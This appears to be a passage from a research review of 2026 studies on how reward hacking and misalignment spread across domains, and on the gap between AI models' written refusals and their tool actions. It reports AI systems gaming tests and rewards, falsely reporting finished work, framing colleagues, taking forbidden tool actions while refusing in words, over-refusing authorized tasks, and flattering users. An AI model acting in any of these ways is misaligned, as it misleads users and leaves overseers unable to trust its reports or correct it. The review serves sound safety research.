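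A team in the MATS research fellowship got a much milder result in 2026 from two models with downloadable weights, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. The team trained them with RL alone, on a varied set of flawed coding environments, without telling them about the flaws beforehand. Both models learned to cheat and cheated more than before on some new tasks, but on others they gave up after trying one trick. Their scores on six tests of wider misconduct, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, stayed close to zero. The team also tried to provoke broad misconduct by adding an instruction that called cheating evil and forbade it. The models soon went back to cheating but still behaved normally elsewhere.

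Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on some of the same environments. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new coding tasks that were impossible because their tests contradicted the instructions. The model also took harmful actions slightly more often in a test of agents under temptation, but extreme misconduct like that seen after training on insecure code stayed near zero.

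Other experiments did produce wider misconduct. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.3 70B 103 programming problems with wrong tests and hints about how to cheat. After RL, the model cheated almost every time. It also scored worse on tests where it could blackmail someone, frame a colleague or deceive a user. Copies trained on a repaired version of the environment showed no such change, so the wider misconduct probably came from the cheating rather than from RL on code itself.

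Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce a November 2025 study by Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat in its coding environments became misaligned on unrelated tests. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reports mixed results from two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models. The models usually learned to cheat, but wider misconduct varied by model and test. In the worst run that followed the planned procedure, an Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but misbehaved in only 4% of trials that tempted it to disrupt a monitoring system.

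The remaining experiments used imitation, alone or followed by RL. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) is a collection of mostly harmless cheats, such as filling a thank-you note with words like "grateful" because the grader counts them. Models trained to imitate them also cheated on new tasks, and some became misaligned in other ways. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training models on 13 kinds of coding exploit and testing them on 13 others. GPT-OSS 20b used the unfamiliar exploits in about 25% of cases without being asked, while Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%. The models differed more in their tendency to cheat than in their ability, since both found about 35% when the prompt told them to look for exploits.

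| Study | Model | Training | Did cheating reach new tasks? | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Opus-class Claude | RL in 80 flawed environments | Yes | Severe in pursuit of a score, none apparent otherwise |
| MATS team, 2026 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120b | RL alone, varied coding tasks | Some | Almost none |
| Khursheed and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | RL on coding tasks | Yes | Slight, nothing extreme |
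| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | RL with hints about the cheats | Not the focus | Yes |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | RL with hints or documents about the cheats | Not the focus | Inconsistent |
| *School of Reward Hacks* | Several | Imitation | Yes | In some models |
| EleutherAI | GPT-OSS 20b, Qwen 3 32B | Imitation | Often in GPT-OSS, rarely in Qwen | Not measured |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Mainly Qwen, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Imitation, then RL | Yes | Not measured |

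### Knowing the cheats beforehand

The MATS team suggested that models might become more broadly misaligned if they know about reward hacking before RL begins. A model that has read about reward hacking may associate it with bad character. Without that association, a model that discovers a trick by itself may learn only how to use the trick.

Golechha and colleagues' results offer some support. They taught some models about the cheats by training them on invented articles and blog posts, and described the cheats to others in the prompt. The smaller Olmo model's average misconduct score was about 4% with the prompt description and 10% to 13% with the documents. But the larger Olmo model scored about 6% either way, and in two of the four models the documents raised misconduct before any RL.

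In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that discuss cheating without demonstrating it can make a model cheat more or less. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to expose flaws. The model then approved of cheating when questioned, even under pressure to change its answer. Yet after RL it was more misaligned than copies not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the copies.

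A short instruction in the RL prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case worked much better. The model still learned to cheat, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that never cheated. Similarly, in the insecure-code experiment, a legitimate reason for the bad code prevented broad misalignment. Golechha and colleagues did not get the same clear benefit from such instructions, so developers can't rely on them for every model. Prior knowledge of cheating evidently affects the outcome, but how a model interprets cheating may matter more.

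### Imitation and RL

The best evidence that the training method matters comes from Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, the two models that produced the null result. Both became broadly misaligned when the MATS team trained them to imitate insecure code, so they were capable of it. However, the imitation examples contained a different fault from the one that RL rewarded.

RL can cause broad misconduct even without bad answers to copy, as it did in Jose and Stastny's experiment and in OpenAI's earlier work with inaccurate advice. A more useful distinction may be between what starts the cheating and what strengthens it.

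Khalifa and colleagues tested this with their number puzzle. When they trained eight models directly with RL, only two learned to cheat. They then trained models to imitate about 15,600 of o4-mini's solutions before RL. All of these solutions had passed the tests, but about 1.2% were cheats. Several models that had not learned to cheat under RL alone now did so within 100 steps of RL, and one eventually cheated in 96% of its answers. Llama 3.1 8B continued to solve the puzzles honestly. When the team removed the cheats from the examples for the most susceptible model and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

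The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% in one Qwen model and from 3% to 38% in another. The second model had learned to disable the test on the puzzles, but cheating on the new problems meant writing the expected answers into the code, so the models had learned more than one way to cheat. The exact rates are uncertain because an AI judge identified the cheats, and its agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial.

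### Variety of tasks and consistency of character

Golechha and colleagues' environments allowed three cheats, which a model could use without paying much attention to the problem. The MATS environments required many. The MATS team reasoned that a model that repeats one trick might come to treat cheating as part of its identity, while a model that needs many tricks might instead learn them as a set of techniques. Their own null result fits this idea, as does Khursheed and colleagues' work with some of the same environments.

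The result from Anthropic's 80 environments fits less well, because that model did serious harm despite the number of tasks. But the harm depended on a score, which is closer to a general habit of seeking rewards than to an evil character. Variety may reduce general malice without preventing a model from doing harm to raise its score. Model size and the amount of training also differed greatly between these experiments, and no team has varied the number of cheats while holding everything else fixed.

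Another proposal is that some models have a more consistent persona, so a change in how they act in one setting carries over to all the others. Claude models might then misbehave more widely than GPT-OSS models after the same training. This would explain Anthropic's 2025 result, but the company's 2026 model behaved well where it detected no grader, which is not what we would expect from a single corrupted persona.

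Khursheed and colleagues first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that forbade gaming evaluations. The model still learned to cheat at coding, but on the very different text tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, it cheated only about half as often as the model without a constitution. Character training can evidently limit how far cheating spreads, even when it doesn't stop cheating where RL rewards it. Neither these researchers nor the other teams measured how consistent the persona was, so the proposal remains largely untested.

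A model's family predicts the outcome about as well as any of these explanations. In several laboratories, GPT-OSS models learned to cheat fairly easily and seldom became broadly misaligned through RL, whereas Qwen 3 was slow to learn to cheat. EleutherAI had so much trouble teaching Qwen to cheat through RL that it moved its project to GPT-OSS. Results from one family are therefore a poor guide to another, and published work may overrepresent the experiments that succeeded.

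### What seems to spread

Most of these experiments that tested for cheating on new tasks found it, but only some of those that tested for general malice did. A model trained against a strong check that can be cheated may carry a tendency to seek the score into other tasks. The evidence for this comes mostly from tasks that resemble coding, and even this tendency was inconsistent in the MATS experiment.

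If this is right, the uses most at risk are those in which a model detects a test or score. An agent that cleans business records may have a checklist to complete or expect another program to review its summary. It could complete the checklist and neglect the records. A question about a quarrel at home presents no obvious test, so learning to cheat at code might not change how the model answers, unless it treats the user's approval as a score. In the earlier formula for a small training step, the product ∇C · ∇R would be negative for cleaning the records and close to zero for the conversation about the quarrel.

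Good training in conversation does not necessarily cancel this effect. While gpt-oss-20b trained on the flawed coding tasks, Khursheed and colleagues used about a quarter of each training step for questions about its constitution, including some about gaming a metric. A judge rewarded answers that followed the rules. The model cheated no less at coding. The extra training might have worked better if it had used long agent tasks, as the coding training did, but the team did not try this.

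Repairing the check works better. Jose and Stastny's repaired environment produced neither cheating nor wider misconduct, and Khalifa and colleagues reduced cheating by penalizing it when the training software detected it. In principle, a small penalty is not enough, because a detected cheat that loses half its reward still earns 0.5, which is more than honest work earns on average on any problem the model solves less than half the time. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, heavier penalties worked better than light ones and reduced cheating on new programming problems from 38% to 15%.

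Customers who force a developer to close loopholes could therefore help people in other domains by removing a cause of bad conduct before it spreads. This works only if customers notice the cheating and the developer traces it to the training that rewarded it.

### What programmers catch

Programmers sometimes catch what a test missed by running the software. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose program failed because database tables were missing. The agent changed some code and said the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and saw the same errors. The agent discovered only then that its new routine was discarding every instruction it was supposed to run.

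In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 cases in which a user corrected an agent or objected to its work. In about 23% of these cases, the agent misreported what it had done. Objections became less frequent over time, but the share that concerned false reports grew. These figures leave out users who discarded or fixed the work without telling the agent.

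They also leave out faults that nobody noticed. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports by coding agents against records of what the agents had done, whether or not anyone had complained, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Some of these claims went beyond the evidence without being false, and some of the false ones may have been honest mistakes rather than reward hacking.

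A rough comparison suggests that programmers miss or ignore many false reports. Yang and colleagues began their search with 1,221 cases in which Tang and colleagues had recorded a complaint about a false report. If all of these came from the 5,785 sessions that the two studies share, there was roughly one complaint for every five sessions. A session can contain many reports, and more than a third of individual reports had something to complain about. These figures come from different samples, but the gap between them is large.

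When users did object in the cases Yang and colleagues followed, resolving the fault took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 more minutes of the agent's working time. About 40% of users' messages in these exchanges expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions. This frustration is a source of market discipline, though users who complain may still keep their subscriptions.

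Users also judge an agent by how much of its code they keep. In the collection of coding sessions described in *SWE-chat* (2026), users kept 44.3% of the agents' code in the April release and 59.4% in the September release. Better models may explain part of the increase, but the September release also covers more than three times as many projects and a different mix of agents.

Some cheats would pass this test as well. Code with the expected answers written into it works on the cases the programmer tries first and fails on others later. Automatic monitors also miss some cheats. Khursheed and colleagues tried three AI monitors on one set of realistic repair tasks, and all three caught a smaller share of the cheats by models with a constitution than of those by the ordinary model. The cheating that remained after character training was apparently harder to spot.

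### From the programmer's reaction to the reward

Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on customers' reactions. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the result. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.3% more often and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

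Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because users are trying to get something done. Even so, Cursor's Composer model found ways to game the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor began counting the broken calls as failures and changed the reward for edits. Customers supplied the reward, but Cursor says it found the second problem through its own monitoring.

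A developer can also look for loopholes before customers encounter them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes coding agents that passed tests by finding a published fix instead of working out their own. The developers had another agent search the training environments for weaknesses, and they fixed what it found and repeated the search until it found no more. After security incidents in 2026 that its pre-release audits gave no sign of, Anthropic renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that reward misconduct. Such repairs can affect the weights that the model uses across tasks, but neither company's work depended on programmers noticing that a particular piece of code was a cheat.

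Having a model judge the work doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a confident report may raise the judge's score. Yang and colleagues cite a system trained to predict what software tools would return, which learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from the judge rose, but its accuracy did not. A developer that rewards reports in this way could teach a coding agent to report success even when its work is unfinished.

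Even direct customer feedback is better at catching faults that appear early. Users usually react within an hour to an edit Composer suggests, though Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer. If a hidden defect takes a month to surface, Cursor could have replaced the model more than a hundred times by then.

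## Good behavior that appears only in some contexts

A developer usually confirms a repair by testing the model on prompts like those that first revealed the fault. A model that has learned to behave well only on such prompts will pass the test and keep the fault elsewhere. Several experiments in 2026 produced models like this, and in others, models refused a request in words while using a tool to carry it out. Good conduct in such models stays within one domain, even though the model uses the same weights in every domain.

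### Faults that appear on cue

Conditional misalignment is bad conduct that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data. To demonstrate it, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of generated recipes, which were harmless for dishes without fish and included a poisonous ingredient for dishes with fish. For the test, they wrote a second version of each of the eight questions from the insecure-code experiment, adding a mention of fish or the sea.

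When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Two other maritime questions drew misaligned answers 4.3% and 1.4% of the time. The team picked these three questions as illustrations, so their rates don't show the average effect. The same model matched the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so that test didn't reveal the problem either.

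The team also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Here the cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as Python text, though the questions had nothing to do with programming. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the cue led GPT-4o to give misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time. Without the cue, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code.

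When the cue was present, training on less bad data did not make the models much safer. Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's misconduct rate only from 25.0% to 22.3%, and GPT-4.1's from 43.3% to 31.2%. Some misconduct remained even at 5%. The model that Wang and colleagues trained on 5% bad data may therefore have had a fault that the usual test questions could not reveal.

These results also qualify the earlier finding that a legitimate reason for insecure code prevents broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the version of the data in which users ask for insecure code to use in teaching. It behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. An innocent explanation in the training data evidently helps, but in some models,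 similar wording in a prompt can then trigger misaligned answers.

### What a later repair leaves behind

A developer that discovers a fault after training can train the model further on good examples. To test this remedy, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o entirely on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good chat answers. They put eight questions 100 times each to three copies of the model. After all 10,000 good answers, the copies gave one misaligned answer in 2,400 to the usual questions and roughly ten in 2,400 (0.41%) with the coding cue. The original GPT-4o gave none.

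The chat examples nearly removed the fault, which had appeared at a rate of about 65% in a coding context before any repair.

The simple picture behind the probit rule, with one overall tendency t and a threshold for each prompt, can help to compare the remedies. Suppose that a cue adds an amount g to t. If the thresholds have mean μ and spread 1, the rate of bad conduct is

Φ(t + g·x − μ)

where x is 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent. The strength of the cue is then g = Φ⁻¹(rate with cue) − Φ⁻¹(rate without cue).

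| Training of GPT-4o | Rate without cue | Rate with cue | Strength of cue g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | 1.2 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | below 0.4% | 22.3% | at least 1.9 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | about 0.04% | 0.41% | 0.7 |

The values of g are rough calculations from separate experiments, not results from the paper, and the last one depends on about eleven answers. They suggest that the two remedies work differently. Diluting the bad data made the model behave much better in general but more sensitive to the cue. Adding good conversations afterwards reduced misconduct in both conditions, even though those conversations came from a general chat dataset.

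A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad conduct seem requested or permitted. Jose and Stastny used it against cheating on coding tasks. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, it suppressed most misconduct on ordinary prompts, but later prompts that resembled the training instruction could bring the misconduct back. In one case, repeating the training instruction made the behavior more common than it had been without the remedy. The team trained models on biographical details that matched Adolf Hitler's. Without inoculation, these models gave Hitler's name as their own in 31% of answers to prompts in the training format. Most inoculated models rarely or never did so, but they did it almost every time when the training instruction reappeared.

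Training methods closer to commercial practice left less misalignment behind. When later given the training instruction, GPT-4.1 produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had learned from inoculated answers it wrote itself, compared with 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning behind each answer in training cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

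All these experiments used small-scale fine-tuning on examples, not RL. However, Dubiński and colleagues point to a similar result in Anthropic's November 2025 study of models that had learned to cheat through RL on code. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misconduct on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of the model as an agent.

### Where complaints would send the repair

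A developer that relies on complaints could unknowingly produce a model that behaves well only in some contexts. Suppose customers of a chat app object to reckless advice. The developer trains the model on good chat answers and tests it with chat questions, and the complaints stop. But the developer and the customers have checked only chat, where the fault was first noticed. A conditionally misaligned model would pass these checks even if it still gave reckless advice in a coding template, because nobody would have a reason to ask for advice that way.

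The reverse could happen when the pressure comes from programmers. Their complaints lead to training examples full of file names, error messages and test results, and a model trained on these might learn to admit failure whenever a prompt contains them. The customer who leaves an agent to clean business records overnight provides few of these cues, and the person who asks about a partner provides none. Programmers would see an honest model, while these other customers might see no improvement. No experiment described here has tested this directly, so it remains an inference from the opposite case.

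Customers would probably catch the faults in the insecure-code experiment, because programmers often write prompts that look like code. The danger is greater when the prompts that trigger a fault come from a domain with weak feedback. If a small share of the training data flattered people who described a quarrel, good examples from programming might suppress the flattery in most conversations but leave it in those about quarrels. Customers write millions of different prompts, so they will come across triggers that no tester would guess. But this leads to a repair only if they recognize the answer as bad.

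### Cues in models that people already use

Commercial training data contains far fewer deliberately bad examples than the data in these experiments, but it can still teach a model to rely on cues. Developers assemble it from separate collections, each meant to teach one kind of behavior. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models also learn accidental features of each collection, such as its vocabulary or layout, and use them to decide how to respond.

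The clearest evidence comes from Tülu 3, a model whose developers have published its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding collection. The model sometimes responds to formally worded questions with unrequested code. Another collection includes about 250 examples that correct false claims about who invented something. After training on it, the model also denied true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues then trained new models without these examples, or with added examples that confirmed true claims. The false denials became less common, which shows that the data caused them. The model also accidentally learned to invent the results of calculations it could not run, and this habit survived reinforcement learning on mathematics.

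The team built a program that searches for prompts that bring out similar faults in commercial models. Gemini 3 kept analyzing a piece of code and treated signs of distress in the user's comments as a distraction. Claude Opus 4.5 answered a message about a child locked in a room as if it were a riddle. When searching for answers that followed the task but ignored the user's other needs, the program kept 75 prompts for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this fault on 91% of its prompts, Gemini 3 on 88%, Opus 4.5 on 39% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 12%.

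The program selected prompts that were likely to cause the fault, so these percentages don't show how often customers encounter it. The faults didn't depend entirely on exact wording, since reworded versions of the prompts usually still failed at rates in the tens of percent. The cause is less certain in commercial models than in Tülu 3, because outsiders can't inspect or change their training data. Still, Murray and colleagues note that models commonly become very focused on the task in coding contexts. A model's good conduct towards an upset person may therefore weaken when that person is asking about code.

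### When good examples cause faults

A developer can remove every bad example from the training data and still teach a model to behave badly in a particular domain. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on advice that was good in its own setting. From one dataset, the models learned to tell researchers to keep and share data so that others could repeat their work. They then became more likely to recommend keeping or sharing phone app users' private data. From another, they learned to recommend selecting farm animals by sex, which is normal in breeding, and then recommended selecting people by sex.

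| Topic of the test | Misaligned answers before training | Misaligned answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Equality between men and women | 0.6% to 3.4% | 29.2% to 51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2% to 2.4% | 11.9% to 31.2% |

A third dataset, with factual descriptions of dangerous acts by animals and soldiers, made two Qwen models give people riskier advice. It had a smaller effect on two Llama models, which had given more risky advice to begin with.

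Each dataset mainly affected the topic it resembled, and results on broad alignment tests hardly changed. Bakman and colleagues found that the internal directions associated with each fault were nearly unrelated, whereas in emergent misalignment different bad datasets often produce similar internal changes. The model probably processes a question about research data and one about app data similarly because they have a similar structure, so training changes its response to both. When the researchers made the model represent the two kinds of question less similarly during training, the faults became less common in most cases.

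The effect is easier to find in this experiment than it would be in practice, because the team wrote each test question to resemble a training question. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the fault but did not eliminate it. The researchers also found the effect using Dolly, an existing public dataset. They selected 391 harmless comparisons from it, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Models trained on these were more likely to judge job applicants by the group they belonged to than models trained on 391 random examples from the same dataset.

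In the privacy experiment, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 on research data did not reliably reduce the fault. But 50 good examples about users' privacy brought its rate back to roughly where it had started. A developer that knows which topic has gone wrong can make this repair with little data.

In a domain with weak feedback, customers may never report the fault to the developer, because they may not realize that an answer about their private data is bad. The broad tests won't reveal it either. Market discipline could even cause the fault, since a developer might add the research examples in response to scientists' requests for better help with their data. The scientists would be satisfied, and a reviewer would see nothing wrong with the new examples.

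### Refusing in words while acting with tools

Much of the evidence that good conduct depends on context comes from comparing what models say with what they do. An early study, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2025), gave 100 harmful tasks to models that could operate a web browser. The models refused such requests in chat, but the agents built on them did not. After people reworded the requests, an agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the tasks and one based on o1-preview attempted 63.

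Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for cases where a model refuses a request but acts on it in the same interaction. They gave six models simulated tools in settings such as medicine, finance and law, along with rules about which data the models could open. A program recorded whether each model attempted a forbidden tool call and whether its final answer refused the request. The benchmark produced 17,420 usable results, about a fifth of them from legitimate requests that served as a control.

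All six models sometimes refused in their written answer while making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told them to check that each action was allowed. GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced personal details with a redaction mark in its written answer but included the real details in its tool call.

For five of the models, a written refusal came with a forbidden tool call in less than 10% of the interactions that called for a refusal. GPT-5.2 reached 21% with a neutral system prompt and 28% with one that encouraged tool use. A model that never refuses would score zero on this measure, so the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call also matters. When the prompt encouraged tool use, that share was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 79% for GPT-5.2, so a customer who relied on GPT-5.2's written refusals would have been badly misled.

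Claude's better record came mainly from using tools less. With the neutral prompt, it avoided forbidden calls in 80% of interactions, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Among interactions with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. People pay for agents to use tools, and using them less often gives little protection once an agent does use them.

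The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Most of the requests used adversarial wording, the tools held no real data, and the models are now several generations old. The scoring also counts it as a breach when a model opens a confidential record, recognizes the problem and then declines to pass it on, which is less serious than exposing the data.

### Matched requests with and without tools

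Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, ran a more controlled comparison with 2,304 prompts about finance, health care, education and law. They wrote each request in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools, and tools with adversarial pressure. They counted only the harmful requests that a model had refused in plain chat. Without adversarial pressure, five older open models made an unsafe tool call on 10% to 52% of these requests. The highest rate was 66%, for Qwen3-14B under adversarial pressure.

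A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of its conduct with tools. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat and Command R 7B refused 67%, but Qwen's rate of unsafe calls on refused requests was about five times as high, partly because Command R seldom called a tool at all. Safety instructions narrowed the gap between chat and tool conduct in every model, from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

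The versions with tools also named the tools the user wanted the model to use, so the wording may account for part of the gap. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by using the same prompts, none of which was an attack, and the same rules with and without tools. Their simulated bank forbade transfers above $1,000 and did not let customers split a larger sum into several payments.

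Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules when it had no tools, but with tools it broke or tried to break them in 63% of the plainest cases and 85% of cases that described the transfer ambiguously, for instance as an internal correction. With tools, Mistral 7B followed the rules in the plainest cases but broke them in 76% of the ambiguous ones. It gave bad advice in up to 18% of cases without tools.

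This is good evidence that access to tools changes conduct without any adversarial pressure, at least in these two older models on this one task. It doesn't show that the models knowingly broke rules they had understood in chat, because advice and transfers are different measures, and some scenarios required arithmetic, which a model can get wrong. Whether the model broke a rule knowingly or made a mistake matters little to a business whose agent has already sent the money.

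### Newer models are more careful

Recent leading models seem much less likely than older ones to take forbidden actions. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 4,000 simulated tasks, including some that looked routine but turned out to require an unauthorized action. GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of these, Claude Opus 4.8 on 99.9% and Kimi K3 on 99.5%. The test doesn't compare models' conduct in chat with their conduct as agents, so it can't show whether the gap between the two has closed. But gaps as large as those in the older models would be hard to reconcile with such high scores.

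The same models did poorly on tasks that looked risky but were fully authorized. GPT-5.5 completed 28.7% of them, Opus 4.8 40.4% and Kimi K3 58.7%. Ordinary mistakes also lower these scores, but excessive caution appears to be a major cause. A version of Qwen3.8-27B with its refusals removed completed 90.2% of the authorized tasks, compared with 37.1% for the standard version. Removing the refusals also lowered the model's safety score on unauthorized tasks from 97.4% to 66.4%.

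Customers notice excessive caution immediately, because the agent refuses work they are entitled to have done. They are less likely to notice an unauthorized action that causes no immediate damage. Market discipline may therefore push developers to make agents less cautious, and doing this crudely would bring back some unsafe actions. *AgentBoundary* describes a better fix, a small separate model that revises an agent's reasoning just before it acts. It raised completion of authorized tasks by 18.2 percentage points on average, and safety on unauthorized ones by 5.4. Like a filter, this module does not change the agent's weights, so it helps only the products that include it.

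### Cues or missing coverage

A model might behave well in conversation and badly as an agent for two reasons. Its training data may have linked good conduct to surface cues, so that it behaves well only when a prompt looks like a conversation. Or its safety training may have taught it how to answer without ever requiring it to decide whether to act.

Strong evidence shows that cues can control conduct. In the insecure-code mixtures, misconduct rose sharply when only the required format changed and the questions stayed the same. In Tülu 3, changing the training data changed the fault. Neither experiment gave a model any real choice about whether to act, so they don't establish that cues explain the gap between refusals and tool calls.

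The missing-coverage explanation fits Anthropic's diagnosis that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. It also fits *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), which reports that safety training on tasks with tools produced large gains in models that had already had other kinds of safety training. After further training to make them more helpful, the models kept 84% of those gains. But adding examples with tools should help under either explanation, because they teach the missing decision and also show the model that good conduct doesn't depend on the format of a conversation.

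Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied seven small open models that could fetch a web page to help with a harmful request. When a model fetched the page, it also refused in writing 33.6% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none of which included tool calls. Harmful use of the tool fell by about 20 percentage points in one model, 55 in another and 62 in a third, and all three still used the tool for nearly all harmless requests.

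Lessons learned in text can therefore carry over to actions. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of either explanation, since the new examples neither covered tool use nor changed the format in which the models had learned to refuse. Perhaps these models' original safety training was too weak. The evidence is limited, because the team trained each model only once and the other four gave unclear results. Two of them stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, and one began repeating itself.

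Measurements inside the models also suggest a partial connection. Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of their five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe tool calls in four models and 90% in the fifth, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. Cartagena and Teixeira had earlier proposed that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate processes. The newer results are consistent with a partial separation but don't show how it arises.

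A better test would vary a prompt's format separately from the model's power to act. Researchers could format an ordinary question as a tool task that requires only an answer. They could also give the model the power to act in what looks like plain conversation, for example by telling it that a certain word in its reply will release a payment. The results would help show whether the model's behavior depends on the format or on its power to act.

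| Change | If conduct depends on cues | If training never covered the decision to act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question in the format of a tool task | Conduct worsens | Little change |
| Power to act in plain conversation | Conduct stays good | Conduct worsens |
| Remove or balance the data that links format to conduct | Gap shrinks | Little change |
| Add good examples with tools | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks |

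The existing studies do not separate these conditions. Gupta and colleagues changed the wording and the tools together. Yu and colleagues kept the wording fixed, but their tools gave the model the power to act and added tool descriptions to its input. Both explanations could be partly right, and how much each one matters may differ between models. OpenAI's trait-trained model, for instance, became less deceptive with tools even though that training had not targeted tool use.

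The answer affects how much other customers can gain from programmers' complaints. If the problem is cues, a developer can take a complaint about a false report on code, write similar cases for business records and conversation, and train on all three without needing complaints from other customers. If the problem is coverage, the developer must first work out which decisions arise in each use, including uses that nobody complains about.

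## How deployed models behave from one use to the next

Researchers built most of the models in these experiments to test one idea at a time. A commercial model has gone through many rounds of training for many kinds of customers, and any of those rounds could strengthen or undo the transfer of behavior from one domain to another. Observations of deployed models seldom isolate a cause, but they show how consistently a model behaves across the uses people pay for.

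### Flattery by topic

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations from its Claude app in March and April. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

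An automatic grader checked Claude's answers for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of all guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

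Relationships made up 12% of the conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. The sycophancy rate for all other topics combined works out to about 7%.

The grader was a Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, so it may overlook flattery of the kind it would produce itself. Anthropic's staff checked a small subset by hand, using conversations users had agreed to share.

Many of these users would have had trouble discovering that the advice was bad. Only 22% mentioned consulting family, friends, professionals or other sources, though more may have done so without mentioning it. Some told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

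### What arguing back explains

Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that staying neutral is harder for Claude when a user gives only one side and objects to its answer, because it is trained to be helpful and empathetic.

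The difference in how often people push back explains very little of the gap between topics. Its contribution is the extra pushback multiplied by the extra sycophancy that comes with pushback:

(0.21 − 0.15) × (18 − 9) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

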